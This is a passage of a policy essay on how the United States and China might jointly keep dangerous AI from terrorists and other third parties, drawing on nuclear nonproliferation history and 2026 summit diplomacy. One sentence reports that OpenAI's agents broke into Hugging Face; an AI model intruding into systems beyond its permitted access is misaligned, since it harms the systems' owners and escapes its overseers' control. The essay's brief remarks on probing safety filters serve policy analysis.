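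A third party may be one side's partner. China helped Pakistan's nuclear programme because it wanted a stronger Pakistan as a counterweight to India, so it did not see the spread of that technology as a loss. Governments can agree more easily on terrorist groups than on client states, though they often disagree about which groups are terrorists.

Open releases are public, which favours an agreement on them. Neither side would need inspectors to find out that the other's companies had published a model. Private transfers and secret training would be much harder to check.

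*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement of that harder kind. Both countries would declare large training runs, and a joint body would check records of how their chips had been used. Daley thinks this could suit both sides if they expect to keep developing AI, if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and if an emergency race to catch up would do more harm than secrecy would do good. A leader that expects its lead to be permanent and decisive has no reason to give warning. President Trump seems to lean towards that belief. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying "whoever wins SI wins", where SI means "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI.

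Inspections also expose secrets. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could tolerate, and that neither came from seismologists. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which would have needed inspections.

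### Denying China the capability

The case for denial is that a capability China lacks cannot leak from China. Even if Chinese companies catch up later, the United States gains some time to prepare. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports roughly this argument from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who sees a continued American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

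Bessent also thinks the American lead in AI makes diplomacy possible. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *US can hold AI talks with China* that Bessent said in May 2026 that the Chinese would not be having the same discussions if they were as far ahead as the Americans were. If he is right, denial and cooperation support each other, because China negotiates to limit its disadvantage.

Bessent overstated the danger from Chinese models when he told CNBC that "any" AI-based attack comes from them. The missile builders in Yemen used Claude, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so denying China chips would not have prevented either incident.

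Denial also leaves already published Chinese models in circulation, and it may strengthen the motive to publish more, because open release partly makes up for a shortage of chips. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that further curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Bessent himself mentions that China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy, although he thinks China's own chips are many years behind.

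### Sharing safeguards and warnings, but not models

A more cooperative position is to share protective measures but not the models themselves. The fullest version comes from an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, spoke there about AI and non-state actors, and Kyle Chan developed his remarks into the lead essay of the Brookings collection.

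Chan makes three proposals. The two countries could agree on common limits for what models may say about hacking, chemistry and biology, so that a malicious user refused by a model from one country could not switch to a model from the other. They could tell each other about people who have tried to misuse models, including example prompts and patterns of behaviour. They could also set up a hotline, which would be useful if, for example, a terrorist group disguised a cyberattack on one country as the work of the other.

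Qi Haotian supports cooperation on three conditions. It should address specific dangers and avoid arguments about political values. It should begin with small steps, such as each country adopting basic safeguards in parallel. It should not hold back poorer countries that want AI for development. Zheng Lefeng adds that two countries are not enough, because malicious users will look for the least regulated system anywhere, and wants the United States and China to take any agreement to the United Nations. Michael O'Hanlon likes the proposals but doubts that they can work while the major powers are preparing to use the same technologies against each other. He ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a formula for coexistence, which suggests he thinks a great deal would have to change.

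Information about misuse is easiest to share when the suspect threatens both countries. An American company that caught Boko Haram using its model would risk little by warning a Chinese developer. But some of Anthropic's most worrying cases involved users who worked for a state or its suppliers, one of them apparently a Chinese defence manufacturer. The United States is very unlikely to tell China which Chinese military engineers it has detected or how it found them. Any exchange would therefore probably cover terrorists and criminals but leave out state programmes, which could benefit most from AI.

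Setting common limits poses a different problem, because specialists would have to compare biology answers to agree on which are dangerous, and each side would learn what worries the other and what its models can do. The two sides could start by agreeing on broad categories without sharing their test questions. This would have some value, since Chinese models currently answer sensitive biology questions much more often than American ones do.

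### The locks on nuclear weapons

The United States faced a similar choice about nuclear safety in the 1960s. It had developed permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons stationed with NATO allies, partly from fear that an allied government or a rogue officer might seize a weapon.

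American officials had good reason to want similar locks on Soviet weapons, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed as many Americans as an authorised one. They made the idea public in December 1962, when John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a speech at an arms control conference. But they kept the designs secret, because the locks were built into the weapons and detailed drawings could have revealed how American warheads worked, and perhaps how to defeat the locks. The Soviet Union later fitted its own locks, but it also had a strong tradition of central control, so it is hard to say how much the American example contributed.

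The same argument came up again with other countries. The *New York Times* reported in 2007 that the Clinton administration had decided against sharing the technology with China, and the Bush administration against sharing it with Pakistan, because they worried that the recipients would learn too much about American weapons. Pakistan, for its part, suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch to disable its bombs. It accepted less sensitive aid, such as helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material.

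AI developers could divide their safeguards in the same way. They can explain why and roughly how they check accounts and screen questions without telling a rival much about their models. The details of a classifier are more sensitive, because anyone who has them can look for questions it misses. A Chinese company might also distrust an American filter for the same reason Pakistan distrusted an American lock.

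AI safeguards are harder to share than locks on bombs, for two reasons. First, a government wants locks on its own bombs because it would be the first to suffer from a mutiny, but a strict biology filter annoys a company's customers and mainly benefits other people, so the company may not want one even for free. Second, the locks worked because a government kept the weapons, whereas a better filter does little to protect a model once its developer has published the weights.

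### Joint nonproliferation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang go further in *Superintelligence Strategy*, arguing that rival powers can jointly keep dangerous AI from terrorists while still competing with each other. They offer a theory of why the competition need not destroy the cooperation.

The theory is called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after mutual assured destruction. If one state seems close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals can sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert interference, move on to cyberattacks, and in the extreme case bomb the data centres. Since every state knows this, none should expect a reckless bid for dominance to succeed. That would meet the condition Daley considers necessary, because a leader that cannot make its lead permanent has less to lose from an agreement.

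The strategy would ask companies to guard their model weights and block misuse. It would also have governments treat advanced chips somewhat like fissile material, with licences, records of resale, and built-in features that help locate the chips. Each government could do much of this alone, out of self-interest, and cooperation would extend these measures to the other country's companies.

The best support for this position comes from nuclear history. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1967, while they were on opposite sides of the Vietnam War. In 1975 both joined the talks among exporters that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. This cooperation required little trust, because neither wanted many more nuclear states. China's record is less encouraging. It stayed outside the treaty until 1992 and helped Pakistan's nuclear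 weapons program in the meantime.

The chip controls in *Superintelligence Strategy* would be hard to present to China as a joint project. A system that can locate a chip stolen by terrorists can also locate one that a Chinese company smuggled past American export controls. By joining, China would help enforce controls aimed at it, unless the United States relaxed them in exchange.

Sabotage also conflicts with nonproliferation, because it requires each country to be able to penetrate laboratories that should be secure against outsiders. One way around this is to aim for security that stops criminals and terrorists but not the best intelligence services, roughly the third of RAND's five levels, though that would be an odd target for a company to adopt openly. The threat of sabotage also doesn't stop anyone from using models that companies have already published.

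### Spreading one's own technology

Some officials would rather supply AI to other countries than restrict their access to it. Their best argument is that these countries will get AI from someone, and the supplier gains a say in how they use it. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping also appealed to fairness at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, warning that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices". He later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of large developing economies.

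The American version relies less on open source and more on alliances and sales. In May, Bessent said the United States would put its best practices and values into AI and then "roll those out to the world".

Both countries have begun to organise their customers into groups. According to The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, the American-led Pax Silica, which aims to secure the supply chain for AI, has 26 signatories. China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization has 37 members, mostly from the Global South. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, and Singapore, an American partner, wants systems that work with either side's AI.

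For the spread of weapons expertise, how an AI model is exported matters more than who exports it. The claim that a supplier gains influence is plausible for hosted services, because the supplier can cut off a customer who passes access to a militia. The claim is weak for open-weight models, where the supplier has no such control, although these models help defenders and researchers in places that could not afford anything else.

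These four positions overlap in practice. The United States restricts China's access to chips while talking to it about incidents and promoting American AI abroad. China proposes export controls while offering open-source AI to developing countries.

### What the talks have produced

The two governments held their first official AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. Zheng attributes its lack of results to different views of the threat, different policies and the political transition in the United States. That November in Lima, the two presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Zheng calls the agreement largely symbolic but takes it as evidence that rivals can agree on which risks are unacceptable.

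The talks came closest to addressing third parties in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing. Bessent announced that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview a month earlier, and according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*, officials mostly feared that criminals or terrorists would use the model to disrupt the financial system.

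On 20 September Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026), so officials who mainly dealt with tariffs were also handling AI.

Xi made a state visit to Washington a few days later. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists among the outcomes an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The American text, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is nearly identical except that it refers to super intelligence. Neither passage defines an incident or mentions terrorists, weapons or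 the protocol that Bessent announced in May.

An incident channel could still be valuable. If one country's AI agents broke into the other's hospital computer systems, or a terrorist group made an attack look like the work of a government, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. But the two governments would use the channel after something had gone wrong, and it would not by itself slow the spread of a dangerous model.

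Testing is a more promising subject for cooperation. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Testing would at least let Chinese developers learn about a model's biological risks before publishing its weights.

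Six days later the United States tightened its controls on chips again, and three days after that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what that meant. Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. No written statement included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The agreement concerns the two countries' own armed forces, not third parties.

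By early December, neither government appeared to have published a protocol on non-state actors. The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. After two and a half years, the two countries have agreed to keep talking and to warn each other of trouble. This is more than they achieved in Geneva, but still far from a common rule on which models their companies may publish.

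### Criticism of the nuclear model

*Superintelligence Strategy* draws heavily on nuclear policy, and some critics think comparing AI to nuclear weapons misleads governments. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) accepts one part of the comparison. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can likewise decide to release a model that may eventually harm millions. She thinks both arrangements give individuals too much responsibility.

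Gibbons also points out that a nuclear weapon does its damage at once, whereas a model does harm later, through people who misuse it. She quotes two experts who argued in *Foreign Affairs* that nuclear weapons offer "no comparable analog" to publishing a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve. This is a strong objection to an inspectorate modelled on the IAEA, which tracks scarce material at known sites. The objection is weaker against the lesson that rivals can agree to keep something from others, because such an agreement depends on the rivals' interests.

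Private ownership of AI models also makes an agreement between governments harder to keep. Washington and Moscow controlled the weapons they were negotiating about in 1967, but companies now decide when to publish a model, so either government can keep a promise about open release only if it has enough authority over those companies. China is drafting export rules for model weights, while the United States has withdrawn its own. Washington might therefore find it harder than Beijing to keep such a promise.

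Gibbons also objects to the popular comparison of AI to the Manhattan Project. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme for "racing to and acquiring" advanced AI, and in 2025 the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The original project built a weapon in secret, and the United States used it within weeks of the first test. A Chinese official who takes the comparison seriously would have little reason to believe American assurances of restraint.

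### How fear of AI could create demand for weapons

Nathan Paxton, a specialist in biological weapons policy, describes a further danger in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*. He asks whether a state could come to want biological weapons because it believes a rival is winning in AI. Most writing on AI and proliferation is instead about whether models make weapons easier to build.

He first argues that such weapons are not obviously useful, because although they are cheap and could be devastating, they are slow and unpredictable. A state's interest in them depends on its wider aims and fears, which can change. He then draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders tend to assume the worst about a rival's ambiguous actions, and that suspicion in one area spreads to others. American politicians and executives say both that AI may become powerful enough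 to end humanity and that China must not share in its advantages. Beijing could take this as a threat and wonder what else the United States is preparing, including in biology. If China then expanded its own biological work as a precaution, the United States would see that as a threat.

Paxton offers no evidence that China has reacted this way, and any of the several steps in his argument might fail. A state that feared American AI might prefer to spend its money on AI, hacking or nuclear weapons. But something similar has happened before. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, and former officials later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The United States had in fact ended its offensive programme in 1969.

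If Paxton is right, denying China advanced AI might reduce what Chinese companies can pass on to others but also give the Chinese state a stronger motive to seek its own weapons. Counts of chips and model releases don't measure this second effect. Better safeguards on American models would not remove the motive, because China has its own biologists and AI. Openness about biological defence research might do more to reduce it, and the two governments could begin that without sharing any models.
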